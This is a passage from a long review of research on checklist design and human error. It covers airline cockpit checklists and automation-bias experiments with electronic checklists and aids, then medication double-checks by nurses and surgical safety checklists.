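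Degani and Wiener support the panel rule with a 1975 experiment by H. R. Booher, who gave people instructions for operating a control panel in different combinations of pictures and printed words. People were most accurate when pictures helped them select and organize the actions and words confirmed the specific steps. Degani and Wiener compare the pictures to the flow and the words to the checklist. This evidence is indirect because Booher's participants were following instructions, whereas pilots on a routine flight are checking settings they have already made many times.

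A checklist that follows the same route as the flow could also lead a pilot to repeat the flow's omissions. Swain and Guttmann's dependence guidelines give some reason for concern, because the two tasks are closely related and often close together in time. However, the checklist names each item, which gives the pilot a prompt that the flow lacked.

Degani and Wiener suggest dividing a long checklist into shorter ones, or into groups for systems such as hydraulics and pressurization, with visible gaps between the groups. Some older aircraft had as many as 76 items to check before starting the engines on the first flight of the day, and 37 at intermediate stops. Many pilots complained that they accidentally skipped items on long lists.

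They cite the psychologist George Miller's 1956 rule that people can hold about seven items in working memory, give or take two. But a pilot reading from a card does not have to remember every item, so a designer can't use Miller's number to decide how long a checklist should be. It is more relevant to a pilot who has run several items together or is trying to remember where the crew stopped.

### Repeating a few critical items

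The right flap setting depends partly on the aircraft's weight and the length of the runway. If the crew set the flaps near the gate and then get a different runway, the setting may be wrong by takeoff. Degani and Wiener therefore suggest checking one or two such items, like flaps and trim, early on the ground and again before takeoff.

One captain's incident report describes how a crew can miss the first check. After a competitor bought the captain's airline, the new procedures did not allow crews to run the taxi checklist while taxiing on one engine. The captain shut down an engine in a long queue and later called for the before-takeoff checklist while rolling onto the runway. The crew had never run the taxi checklist, and when the captain advanced the power levers, an automatic voice warned "flaps/slats." The captain's former airline had used a before-takeoff checklist for single-engine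 taxi that made sure the crew extended the flaps.

As on Northwest 255, a second flaps item would have given the crew another prompt before takeoff.

Degani and Wiener do not recommend repeating many items. They found that repetition was already common on long, detailed lists, and they feared that too much of it would make crews less careful with the whole checklist.

### Finishing the list and finding the place again

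Some airlines print the completion call as the last item on the checklist. Others require the call without printing it, and a few ignore it. Degani and Wiener recommend printing it, because many of the crews they watched skipped or mumbled the call when it was not printed. They do not report how often crews made the call when it was printed.

After a crew started the engines with the before-start list unfinished, the pilot began leaving the card on top of the radar screen until the list was complete. Unlike a spoken call, the card stays visible throughout an interruption. Neither the call nor the card proves that anyone checked the items.

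Several airlines told pilots to say "hold on" when a checklist was interrupted and to name the item where they had stopped. Most of the pilots interviewed said they very rarely did this. Charlotte Linde and Joseph Goguen found the same in their 1987 study of interrupted checklists in simulator training. Saying "hold on" also leaves nothing on the card to show where to resume.

One American airline required crews to restart the list after a hold. Degani and Wiener considered this reasonable only if the list was fairly short. In its circular, the FAA asks crews to repeat only the appropriate section. The UK Civil Aviation Authority recommends verifying the completed actions again after an interruption. With all three methods, crews don't have to rely on remembering where they stopped. But pilots must also repeat answers they gave moments earlier, which may encourage rote responses.

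Pilots had their own ways of keeping their place on the checklist. The most common was to slide a thumb down the left edge of the card, but the lines were often too close together for a thumb to mark just one. Others used a grease pencil, which was awkward at night. Some Boeing 737 pilots pulled out the retractable compass to remind themselves they were still waiting for fuel.

The British guidance recommends a margin of about 19 millimeters so that a thumb does not cover the text, and suggests numbering the actions. It says research has shown that numbering helps people keep their place, but cites no study.

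It also describes a fatal crash in which a first officer skipped a step on the checklist for lowering the landing gear by hand. Two very similar lines contributed to the mistake. The captain had told him to skip some of the checks and was also distracted from flying the aircraft. The guidance recommends using numbers and bold type to distinguish similar lines.

### Choosing the moment

A checklist can also distract a crew. In a 1979 study for NASA, William Monan examined 169 voluntary incident reports about distraction on airline flights and attributed the distraction in 22 of them to checklists. In all 22, the crew had put the checklist ahead of air traffic control requirements.

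Degani and Wiener advise crews to complete the taxi checklist as close as possible to the gate and well away from active runways. In one report they quote, both pilots were busy with a checklist while taxiing and mistook the active runway for a taxiway. The captain braked just short of the runway, and another aircraft passed on takeoff. Degani and Wiener also warn against tying a checklist too closely to another task. For example, a crew that has to finish the list while entering the runway has little time to correct an error.

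The captain must also consider what the other crew members are doing. One flight engineer was still trying to get final loading information when the captain began the takeoff. The crew finished the before-takeoff checklist just 10 knots below the speed that would have committed them to taking off.

Degani and Wiener found a similar problem with landing checklists. At one airline, crews could not call the list complete until the flaps were in their final position. Some crews were still answering items only 500 feet above the height at which they had to decide whether to land. Another airline let crews finish the list once they had extended the first stage of the flaps on the front of the wing.

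In incident reports from 1983 to 1989, Degani and Wiener found no case of an airline or military transport crew landing without extending the flaps. But they found many cases of crews missing other duties while running the checklist just before touchdown. One crew never finished changing to the tower's radio frequency and realized this only after leaving the runway. Extending the flaps changes how the aircraft flies, which reminds pilots of them during an approach. Pilots have almost no such reminders while taxiing, so a flaps check is more valuable before takeoff than late in a landing. The absence of reported landings without flaps supports this distinction, although a voluntary database can miss events.

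Even a quiet moment can be too early for a checklist item that depends on someone outside the cockpit. One crew in Denver reached the fuel item before the fuel had arrived and planned to come back to it. About ten minutes after takeoff, the second officer noticed that nobody had fueled the aircraft. The report estimated that the fuel was not yet on board when crews completed that checklist on about 75 percent of the airline's Denver departures. If the item came later, fewer crews would have to remember to return to it.

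### Rewriting a weak list

This example of checklist design is an invented five-item list that a crew runs while turning onto the runway. It is not suitable for use in a real aircraft.

| Weak before-takeoff list | Answer |
|---|---|
| Lights | On |
| Cabin | Checked |
| Speeds and altimeters | Checked and set |
| Trim | Set |
| Flaps | Set |

In the rewritten version, the crew run the checklist while stopped well short of the runway, once they know which runway they will use. They have already checked the flaps and trim near the gate.

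| Rewritten before-takeoff list | Answer |
|---|---|
| Flap lever | Position read from the lever |
| Flap indicator | Position read from the indicator |
| Trim | Number read from the indicator |
| Takeoff speeds | Speeds read from the displays |
| Cabin report | "Received" or "Not received" |
| Completion call | "Before-takeoff checklist complete" |

The flap check moves from last to first because the crew might not reach the end of the list. The crew gives separate answers for the lever and the indicator because the lever can be in the right position when the flaps are not. The trim check comes next. In some cockpits, this order will make the pilot look back and forth between panels, which is a small drawback given that the critical items come first.

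The card leaves out the expected numbers, so the pilot who answers has to find them in the cockpit, and the other pilot compares them with the takeoff calculation. This gives the crew a chance to notice if a late runway change has made the flap setting wrong. They will miss the mistake if both pilots remember the old number and neither looks it up.

"Checked" is a poor answer for the cabin item because the pilots can't inspect the cabin from their seats. The new item is whether the cabin crew have reported that they are ready, which the pilots can know. The altimeter item moves to a checklist done near the gate, and its answer is the pressure setting. Switching on the lights becomes part of a flow that begins when the pilots get permission to enter the runway, so nobody has to do it early just to finish a checklist.

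The new list still has five checks, plus the completion call, because the separate flap items replace the ones that moved elsewhere. No one has tested this version, and a pilot could still answer "Five" twice without looking.

### How long should a checklist be?

Airlines disagreed sharply about which items belong on a checklist. Degani and Wiener compared two airlines that flew the Boeing 757, leaving out equipment unique to either one. For the period from engine start to just before takeoff, one airline listed 50 items and the other 13.

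The argument for a full list is that a checklist meant to confirm the aircraft is ready should cover every setting that matters. If an item is missing from the list and a pilot forgets it during the flow, the crew may never notice. Legal departments also prefer to include questionable items, according to Degani and Wiener.

Checklists can also grow after an incident. One airline used an automatic sign as the cue for flight attendants to prepare for landing. After two of its aircraft landed with attendants standing in the aisle, an FAA inspector had the airline make the sign a manual item on the before-landing checklist. Degani and Wiener warn against using the checklist as a "dumping site" for such problems, because pilots may take the whole list less seriously.

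Boeing's 757 manual favored a short checklist that included only steps whose omission would directly harm normal operation and left out anything the aircraft's alerting system would report. The Air Transport Association, an airline trade group, recommended nearly the same policy in 1986. Critics replied that computers fail, and pointed to the warning horns that did not sound on Northwest 255 and Delta 1141.

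Simple arithmetic helps show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose the short list's 13 items are all among the long list's 50, and the flow is equally likely to leave any of the 50 wrong. A crew using the short list will not check the other 37, which account for 74 percent of the wrong settings. Crews using the long list would have to miss more than 74 percent of errors to let more through than crews who executed the short list perfectly. But if errors in those 37 items are harmless or the aircraft reliably reports them, only the 13 critical items matter, and the short list is better if crews check those 13 more carefully than they would on the long list.

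Degani and Wiener did not measure how many errors crews caught with either list, but their observations point to problems with both kinds. Crews tended to take shortcuts on long lists. The two 757 crews who skipped their checklists had a short one, though it may not have been the 13-item list.

Shortening a checklist therefore does not guarantee that crews will use it. The stronger argument for removing an item is that forgetting it would do little harm, or that the crew would notice the omission in time some other way. Degani and Wiener thought airlines would never agree on which items to include. They also noted that an airline would find it hard to defend a minimal list after an accident.

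### How the guidance has changed

In 1990, FAA inspectors had no internal criteria for checklist design, and each could approve or reject an airline's checklist largely on their own views. The FAA's handbook and 2017 circular now give inspectors and airlines more guidance, including the advice described earlier on critical items, interruptions and configuration changes.

The UK Civil Aviation Authority first published CAP 676 in 1997, mainly as advice on physical design and layout, and added material on common errors and a tool for assessing checklists in January 2006. CAP 676 shares several rules with Degani and Wiener, including specific answers, short groups of related items, a logical or panel order and a completion call. It puts the most urgent actions first on an emergency list so that the crew can deal with the fault quickly, whereas Degani and Wiener put critical items first mainly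 to protect them from interruptions.

The authority's web page lists CAP 676, under the title *Guidelines for the Design and Presentation of Emergency and Abnormal Checklist*, as withdrawn with a date of November 20, 2026, and gives no replacement. The authority also notes there that European regulations had made parts of the document out of date. It lists the companion document, *Guidance on the Design, Presentation and Use of Electronic Checklists*, as withdrawn in the same month.

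The later guidance puts more emphasis on testing. CAP 676 recommended trying a new emergency list in a simulator under a range of realistic conditions, preferably with some ordinary airline pilots. Designers would time the crews, record their errors, revise the list and repeat the trials until errors and workload were acceptable. Degani and Wiener's 16 guidelines do not include such a test.

*Designing Flightdeck Procedures* (Barshi, Mauro and colleagues, 2016) also treats design as a process that continues after an airline introduces a procedure. Degani was a co-author. The FAA helped fund the work and NASA published it, but neither agency endorsed its opinions. The process has seven steps, from deciding whether a procedure needs to change to monitoring how pilots use it. Like Degani and Wiener's 1990 work, the paper advises analyzing the task first and adapting procedures to the airline's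 own operation. It also warns against "band-aid" fixes that leave the underlying cause in place, much as Degani and Wiener had warned against adding an item after every incident.

Barshi and colleagues report that in one carefully evaluated case, pilots made 84 percent fewer observed errors with procedures developed in this way. This is more direct evidence than an incident report can provide, but it comes from a single case and concerns a whole design process, so it can't show how much any one rule, such as answering with a value, contributed.

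## Experiments in simulators and training

In a simulator, a researcher can give every crew the same fault at the same moment and count how many respond. On a routine flight, the researcher has to wait for something to go wrong and may not recognize it when it does. Researchers have mostly used simulated faults to study electronic checklists and other automated aids.

### How an electronic checklist works

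An electronic checklist appears on a cockpit screen. A pointer marks the pilot's place, for example by changing an item's color when it is done. A memory stores any item the pilot skips, and most systems will not move on to the next list until the pilot has dealt with it. Some systems also have sensing, in which the computer reads the position of a switch or lever, such as the flap lever, and marks the item complete only if the setting is right. Sensing can't confirm items such as speaking to the cabin crew.

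*Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists* (Boorman, 2001) examined two decades of airliner accidents for Boeing to see which ones an electronic checklist might have prevented. *Commercial Aircraft Electronic Checklists* (Myers, 2016), a literature review, describes the three versions Boorman considered. The simplest has no connection to the aircraft's systems. The second can read switch positions and display the right list at the right time. The most advanced also alerts the pilots if they reach a critical phase of flight with a checklist unfinished.

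The Delta and Northwest crashes show why the difference matters. On Delta 1141, a list that sensed the flap position would have kept the flaps item marked incomplete even after the first officer answered "Fifteen, fifteen, green light." The Northwest crew never started their taxi checklist, so they would have needed the version that raises an alert. Either system would have had to be working, and the warning horns on those two aircraft were not.

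Boorman, an employee of a company that sells electronic checklists, concluded in hindsight that the most advanced version could have prevented 19 accidents. That conclusion depends on pilots responding to what the screen shows them.

Early systems also had faults. Degani and Wiener found one device that erased skipped items from its memory if the pilot switched to another list. One manufacturer used green for finished items, and another used it for unfinished ones. The Airbus A320 displayed only the takeoff and landing lists, so its crews read the others from a card.

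A memory also helps little if pilots misunderstand when it will show them something. In one incident report, the tower told a crew leaving San Diego that a hatch appeared to be open. The aircraft was not pressurizing. The captain called up the stored messages on the alerting display and found two open doors listed. The reporting pilot had cleared the screen before engine start, as the airline had taught, and believed that any message that still applied would reappear on its own. Colleagues who flew the same aircraft shared this mistaken belief.

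### Electronic lists against paper

Two early experiments found that crews made fewer errors with a computer than with paper. In 1980, Rouse and Rouse tested an on-board computer that displayed each procedure and dimmed the items already done. According to Degani and Wiener, crews using it made fewer errors and worked faster than with the paper checklist.

Rouse, Rouse and Hammer followed this in 1982 with a computer that could also sense the aircraft's state. They tested it in a flight simulator with normal and abnormal procedures. The computer again led to significantly fewer errors than paper, but this time paper was significantly faster. The researchers predicted that training or a better keyboard would remove the delay, and the 1980 result gives some reason to think that a screen need not be slow.

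In an unpublished simulator study, Boeing later found 46 percent fewer errors with its electronic checklist than with paper. Myers repeats the figure without saying how many crews took part or what Boeing counted as an error, so it is weaker evidence than its size suggests.

Myers also describes a 1998 experiment by Sharno, Dror and Degani, in which 20 Boeing 747 crew members looked up information and calculated aircraft performance. They gave 1.3 times as many correct answers with electronic documents as with paper, and responded twice as fast. This is good evidence that a computer helps people find things, but we can infer little from it about whether a pilot will look at a switch.

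Barron compared a digital emergency checklist with the paper handbook, using 20 New Zealand air force pilots in a simulator of the T-6C training aircraft. The digital list had a better interface, but Barron concluded that improving the checklist's wording and placing it in front of the pilot would do more for safety than moving it to a screen. The pilots flew alone, and Barron notes that some findings may not apply to two-pilot aircraft.

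### What crews leave to a self-sensing list

An electronic checklist that senses switch positions can catch a false answer, but it can also give pilots a reason to stop looking at the switches. A 1990 NASA experiment tested how crews behave when the computer does more of the checking.

*Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) describes an experiment in which twelve two-pilot crews from one major airline flew a simulated short-haul trip of four legs, after a day of training. Four crews used a paper checklist. Four used a "manual-sensed" list, in which a pilot had to touch every item on the screen before the computer checked the setting. The other four used an "automatic-sensed" list, in which the computer scanned the aircraft as soon as a pilot called up the list and turned the completed items green, so the pilots only had to deal with the rest. The computer could sense about 70 percent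 of the items.

On the last leg, just after takeoff from San Francisco, an engine fire warning came on for nine seconds and went out. Another aircraft reported hitting birds. Both of the simulated aircraft's engines had lost power, but the right one was much worse, with very little thrust and an audible vibration. Shutting down the left engine was a mistake because it left the crew dependent on the more badly damaged one.

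*Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) reports that one of the four paper crews then shut down the left engine, compared with five of the eight electronic crews. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives shutdown rates of 25 percent with paper and 75 percent with self-sensing lists for a study it doesn't name. The 25 percent matches the one in four paper crews, which suggests that the figures come from this experiment. If they do, three of the five electronic crews that shut down the engine had the automatic list and two had the manual one.

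An experienced pilot also sat in the simulator's jumpseat and rated the crews from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent):

| Checklist | Crews that shut down the left engine | Rating for checklists, procedures and aircraft handling | Rating for communication and decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 1 of 4 | 3.7 | 3.88 |
| Manual-sensed | 2 of 4 | 3.6 | 3.83 |
| Automatic-sensed | 3 of 4 | 4.2 | 4.3 |

The observer gave the highest ratings to the group in which the most crews shut down the wrong engine. The crews with the automatic list also finished the after-start checklist significantly faster than the others. A crew that works quickly and smoothly with a screen full of green items can look competent to someone watching. But the ratings covered far more than the decision about which engine to shut down, and the observer could see which checklist each crew was using.

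Mosier and colleagues thought that the automatic checklist encouraged crews to rely on it instead of the aircraft's instruments, and so to gather less information. The crews that kept both engines running had discussed more information about the aircraft's condition. The researchers saw the same danger when crews carried out the steps from memory. A pilot who recites a list by heart or accepts a green screen can finish the list without consulting the instruments.

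The eight crews in the paper and automatic groups are too few to show whether the type of checklist affected the decision. If it made no difference and four of the eight would have shut down the left engine anyway, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as one against three almost half the time. The decision also came in an emergency, so the experiment doesn't show how often the same crews would have missed a wrong setting on a normal checklist.

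Degani and Palmer nevertheless saw evidence that a list designed to duplicate all of the pilots' own monitoring may have a drawback. Requiring pilots to touch the screen for every item was one attempt to keep them involved, but a pilot can do that as automatically as saying "Set." The FAA's 1996 circular on electronic checklists, quoted by Myers, advised that calling out some items "may be necessary to ensure total crew awareness."

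### Watching less when a computer helps

Larger experiments with students have measured how an automated aid changes what people notice. Skitka describes one with 80 undergraduates in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Each student flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed buttons when they passed points on a map or when a gauge moved into its red zone.

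Half of the students had an automated aid that indicated which button to press and when. The experimenters told them that the gauges and map were always right but the aid was not always right. Of the 100 events in the session, the aid failed to mention six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Missing an event because the aid was silent counted as an omission error, and following a wrong instruction counted as a commission error.

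| Average result per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, out of the 6 on which the aid was silent | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it did not report, while those without it missed 3 percent of the same events. The students with the aid also followed 65 percent of its wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen.

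They still did better overall, by about five events in 100. The aid was worth having if all errors are equally serious, but not if the few events it missed were the dangerous ones.

The 3 percent figure probably makes the students who worked without help look better than they were. On the six critical events, the experimenters counted any button press as noticing, even a press of the wrong button. On the other 88 events, these students had to respond correctly, and they did so only 82 percent of the time. The gap between the two groups on the silent events is still too large for the scoring rule to explain, because the experimenters applied the same rule to both.

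On average, the students underestimated the aid. They believed that it alerted them to 81 percent of events, when it actually alerted them to 94 percent. Those who felt that it took over responsibility for the gauges and map tended to make more of both kinds of error. This is only a correlation, and the students answered after the session, when they already had some idea of how they had done.

Professional pilots can make the same kind of error. Aviation Today describes other simulator trials in which pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco and received a false engine fire message. Before the flight, experimenters had reminded them of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all of them shut down an engine anyway. Afterwards, they said on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They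 knew the rule, so teaching it again would probably not have helped.

### Does a second person help?

Skitka's report also describes an experiment that compared people working alone with people working in pairs on the same task. The 144 students worked as 48 pairs and 48 solo operators. In each pair, the "pilot" used the joystick and pressed the buttons. The "co-pilot" shared responsibility for watching the screen and also had multiplication problems to do, which represented a real co-pilot's other work. The aid again failed to mention six events and gave six wrong instructions.

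The experimenters varied the training too. One group learned that they *could* check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and a second learned that they *must*. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half the participants in each group, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with every instruction.

On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Working in pairs made no significant difference to either figure. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reached the same conclusion in a journal article on crews and solo performers.

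The second person added little protection. A miss rate of 1.85 in six is about 31 percent. If two people each missed 31 percent of events independently, both would miss the same one less than 10 percent of the time. The co-pilots were busy with arithmetic, so they were probably less watchful than someone working alone, but the experiment doesn't support the idea that adding a person multiplies the protection. In a companion NASA study, professional pilots in two-person crews also made these errors. That study had no solo pilots for comparison, so it can't show whether the second pilot reduced the number of errors.

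Learning about the two errors led participants to follow fewer wrong instructions but had no effect on omissions. Participants with this training followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for those told that they could check and 3.31 for those told that they must. Only the first group did significantly better than the others, and it still followed more than two in five wrong instructions.

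The "Verify" prompt had no effect. It appeared with every instruction, right or wrong, so it gave no information about when checking would help. A cockpit checklist has the same weakness, since it requires the same checks on every flight.

This experiment tested a second person who was told to help keep watch, not a challenge-response checklist. Nobody read out an item, and the co-pilot did not have to inspect a particular gauge or say what it showed. A second person with a specific item to check and a value to report might do better, but these experiments did not test that.

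### Holding people accountable

Expecting to answer for the result might offset any tendency people have to watch less closely when they feel that a computer is responsible. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) tested this idea in two populations and reported a benefit among people who saw themselves as accountable.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether the effect of accountability on automation bias depends on what people are accountable for. Participants made fewer omission and commission errors when the experimenters held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This suggests that an organization should specify what employees must account for, because having to explain wrong answers gives them a reason to check carefully, while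 having to explain delays gives them a reason to hurry.

The results with professionals were less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots of highly automated aircraft fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling some of the pilots they would be accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever they had been told, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors.

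One possible explanation is that professional pilots already answer for their flying, so an experimenter's instruction may have added nothing to what they felt. Another is that conscientious pilots both check more and describe themselves as accountable, so the feeling accompanies careful checking without causing it. The researchers looked for the link between feeling accountable and checking only after the planned comparison had failed to show an effect, so it is more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for drawing conclusions.

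The same pilots tended to "remember" seeing signs that they would have expected but that had not been there. The Delta crew's testimony that they would have checked the flaps out of habit has a similar problem. Asking people to explain their decisions afterwards may encourage them to check next time, but their explanations are weak evidence of what they looked at.

### Showing student pilots their own scores

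William Rantz and colleagues tried giving pilots feedback on their checklist use, which pilots rarely get in flight. In a study published in 2009, eight college students with instrument ratings flew a set pattern on a computer-based training device. At first, the researchers discussed only the students' flying after each flight. Later they added a graph showing how accurately each student had completed the checklists, and praised any improvement.

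Checklist performance became nearly perfect. The researchers then stopped giving the graphs and the praise, and performance stayed high.

Eight students is a small sample, but the design was better than a simple before-and-after comparison because the researchers introduced the feedback to different pairs of students at different times. If practice alone had caused the improvement, students still waiting for feedback should have improved too.

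Rantz and Van Houten repeated the approach in 2011 with paper and digital lists in a simulator of a more modern aircraft. Before the feedback, pilots completed 38 percent of the items correctly with paper and 39 percent with the digital list. Both figures rose to nearly 100 percent with feedback and stayed there after it ended, including on follow-up flights. The nearly equal starting scores suggest that moving a list to a screen does not by itself make pilots use it.

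These are the largest improvements in any of the experiments, partly because the pilots had so much room to improve. The airline crews that Berman watched already carried out most items properly, so feedback could not raise their scores nearly as much.

Whether the effect lasts may also depend on the setting. A student who has recently seen graphs of every missed item has good reason to think the researchers are still counting. An airline pilot flies for years without anyone counting missed items, and Dismukes and Berman expect checking habits to erode under those conditions. Continued good performance over a series of training flights doesn't show what would happen over several thousand ordinary ones.

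The score also measured how well pilots carried out the checklist, not whether they would catch an error. To test whether feedback improves detection, researchers would need to move a switch without telling the pilots and see whether the trained pilots were more likely to notice.

### Challenge-response against do-verify

None of the experiments above compared challenge-response with do-verify. Challenge-response refers to who speaks, and do-verify refers to the order in which crews act and read the checklist, so researchers would need two separate experiments. One would test whether crews catch more errors with do-verify than with read-do. The other would test whether they catch more when one pilot reads the items aloud and another answers than when one pilot does both.

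A database search for Degani and Wiener's 1990 study confirmed Wiener's earlier testimony that there was hardly any research to draw on. Most later experiments examined what a computer should do rather than the spoken exchange. Britain's CAA based its guidance for electronic checklists on a risk analysis, a literature review and observations of commercial flights. The closest thing to a trial of the spoken formats is still Albright's informal timing in one flight department, which did not use planted errors.

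A proper test of checklist formats would need many crews. If crews using one format miss 20 percent of wrongly set switches and crews using another miss 10 percent, researchers would need about 200 planted errors for each format to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. They could plant only a few per flight, because a crew that finds several wrong switches will start searching for more, unlike on a routine flight. With four errors per crew, the test would take at least 50 crews for each format, compared with four in NASA's electronic checklist experiment.

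## Trials in hospitals and on railways

Nurses check medicines in pairs, surgical teams read checklists aloud, and Japanese train crews point at signals and call out what they show. All three practices resemble a cockpit format, and researchers have tested them on far more people than a flight simulator can handle. Nurses at one Sydney children's hospital gave about 1,800 doses a day. Researchers there could compare each dose they watched with the doctor's order, which let them count errors as well as missed checks.

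### Two nurses, one dose

Johanna Westbrook and colleagues followed 298 nurses at that hospital in 2016 as they gave 5,140 doses. Observers recorded how the nurses did each check. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then looked for errors.

The hospital required an independent double-check for most medicines, and its written policy included a flow chart showing who did what. Of the 3,563 doses that needed this check, 36 (1.0 percent) got it. Another 3,296 (92.5 percent) got a primed check, in which one nurse told the other at least one of the details to be checked. The remaining 231 got an incomplete check or none.

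Westbrook and colleagues found 72 errors per 100 double-checked doses and 71 per 100 doses without a full check. The rates are high because the researchers counted any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, apart from errors of timing. After they adjusted for differences between patients, nurses and working conditions, double-checked doses had 11 percent lower odds of an error, with a plausible range from 35 percent lower to 21 percent higher. A modest benefit is therefore possible, and the comparison group was small, at 231 doses. The study can't show whether independent checks work, because the nurses hardly ever did them.

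The result was different for medicines that one nurse could give alone. Nurses asked for a second check on 416 of the 1,577 doses of these medicines. Those doses had 29 errors per 100, against 37 for the rest, and the difference remained after adjustment. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask, so some of these checks probably began with a doubt, and a nurse in doubt may listen to the answer more carefully than one who needs a second signature.

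In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an ethnographic study of children's units, one nurse explained why the required check felt pointless when the dose had not changed for three shifts: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today." A pilot who answers from memory of an earlier flight relies on the same reasoning. The researchers concluded that staff had come to use primed checks to satisfy the two-signature rule when units were short of people and time.

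Simulations show that a poor double-check can miss errors. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, researchers recorded 29 errors that nurses could have caught at the double-check, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the two nurses went over the incorrect step together without noticing the error. Staff in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, an exercise with planted hazards, carried out a median of one of the seven items in a proper double-check.

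### Is an independent check better?

Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies and rated only three as good. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no significant difference, and one measured only whether nurses did the check. None of the 13 measured harm to patients.

The largest trial in the review, published in 1992, took place on three Australian geriatric wards. Two wards switched between one nurse and two, while the third always used two. Over 129,234 doses, the researchers found 2.98 errors per 1,000 with one nurse and 2.12 with two. They relied partly on voluntary incident reports, which may be why their rates are so far below Westbrook's.

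The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American nonprofit, replied to the review with *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. It agreed that good studies were scarce but defended independent checks when hospitals use them selectively. Both positions fit the evidence available in 2019, since few researchers had separated independent checks from primed ones.

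Researchers at Macquarie University in Sydney published a more direct test in March 2026. Working in pairs, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals completed 41 two-hour simulations. Each pair gave some sets of medicines with single checks and others with independent double-checks, in random order. The researchers had planted errors in both kinds of set.

| Planted errors detected | Single check | Independent double-check |
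|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Nurses with less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| More experienced nurses | 63.2% | 82.5% |

The overall gain and the gain among experienced nurses were statistically significant, but the drop among newer nurses could have been due to chance. Newer nurses also found 26 percent more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. The researchers call this social loafing, which means putting less effort into a task because someone else shares it. The double-check took about five minutes longer per set of medicines.

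These figures allow a rough test of the dependence formulas. A nurse checking alone missed 33.7 percent of the errors, so two independent nurses would both miss about 11 percent. The pairs actually missed 22.3 percent, close to the 22.5 percent given by Swain and Guttmann's formula for high dependence. The closeness of the match is partly luck, and both nurses in a pair may have missed the same errors because some were hard for anyone to spot. Still, even a check that researchers set up to be independent gave much less protection than multiplying the nurses' individual miss rates would predict.

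Some hospitals may be able to stop requiring double-checks on high-risk medicines. Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, an opinion article, cites an evaluation that followed 4,417 children for 40 months after the checks stopped being mandatory. It found no rise in errors, length of stay or deaths in hospital. But the group was too small to rule out rare disasters. Even if none of the children had a particular kind of accident, its true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,500.

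### A specific item against a general reminder

White and colleagues (2010) tested the wording of the checklist. Ten chemotherapy nurses checked infusion pumps set up by an actor playing a colleague. The researchers had planted errors in some of the pumps, labels and orders. Each nurse checked seven pumps with the unit's old checklist and another seven with a revised one.

Nurses on the unit routinely ignored an instruction at the top of the old list to compare the drug label with the patient's armband. The revised list made this check a separate item and specified which details to compare. It also added a general reminder to stop and consider whether the order made sense for the patient.

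| Planted error | Detected with old list | Detected with revised list |
|---|---|---|
| Pump set wrongly | 90% | 80% |
| Wrong patient | 15% | 80% |
| Drug label does not match the order | 45% | 60% |
| Order unsuitable for the patient | 0% | 0% |

Only the difference for the wrong patient was statistically significant. The specific item made a large difference, but the reminder to think did not help anyone catch an unsuitable order. The experiment tested ten nurses for one session each, so it can't show whether the new item would still work after a thousand uses.

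White and colleagues had also rearranged the list so that nurses would read the pump's settings before looking at the order. They thought this would make the check more independent, but it did not improve detection. They explained this as the nurses' expectation moving to a later step, where a nurse who had just copied a wrong setting from the pump expected to find the same number on the order.

### Surgical checklists

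The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through before anesthesia, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. Usually one person reads the items aloud and colleagues answer, much as in challenge-response. Some items are checks, such as confirming the patient's identity, and others are meant to start a conversation, such as asking everyone to give their name and role.

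Alex Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced the surgical checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries and compared patients before and after. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) made the same comparison using records from 101 Ontario hospitals that had adopted surgical checklists.

| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
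| Deaths before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |
| Were the changes statistically significant? | Yes | No |

The Ontario result is compatible with anything from a 20 percent fall in the odds of death to a 3 percent rise. The checklist may therefore have had a worthwhile benefit, but the result is hard to reconcile with deaths falling by nearly half, as they did in the eight hospitals.

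Both studies compared results before and after the checklist was introduced, without a control group of hospitals that didn't use it. The hospitals in Haynes's study had agreed to join a safety improvement project, and their staff knew that researchers were collecting data, so the staff may have become more careful in other ways. Ontario's routine records probably missed some complications that a researcher on the ward would have found, but they are less likely to have missed deaths.

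Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, argued in a commentary on the Ontario study that the checklist had probably failed because teams were not really using it. Ontario required hospitals to report their compliance publicly, which gave them a reason to record a checklist as complete even if the team had not gone through it. Leape also thought the study, which compared the three months before adoption with the three months after, gave teams too little time to change how they worked.

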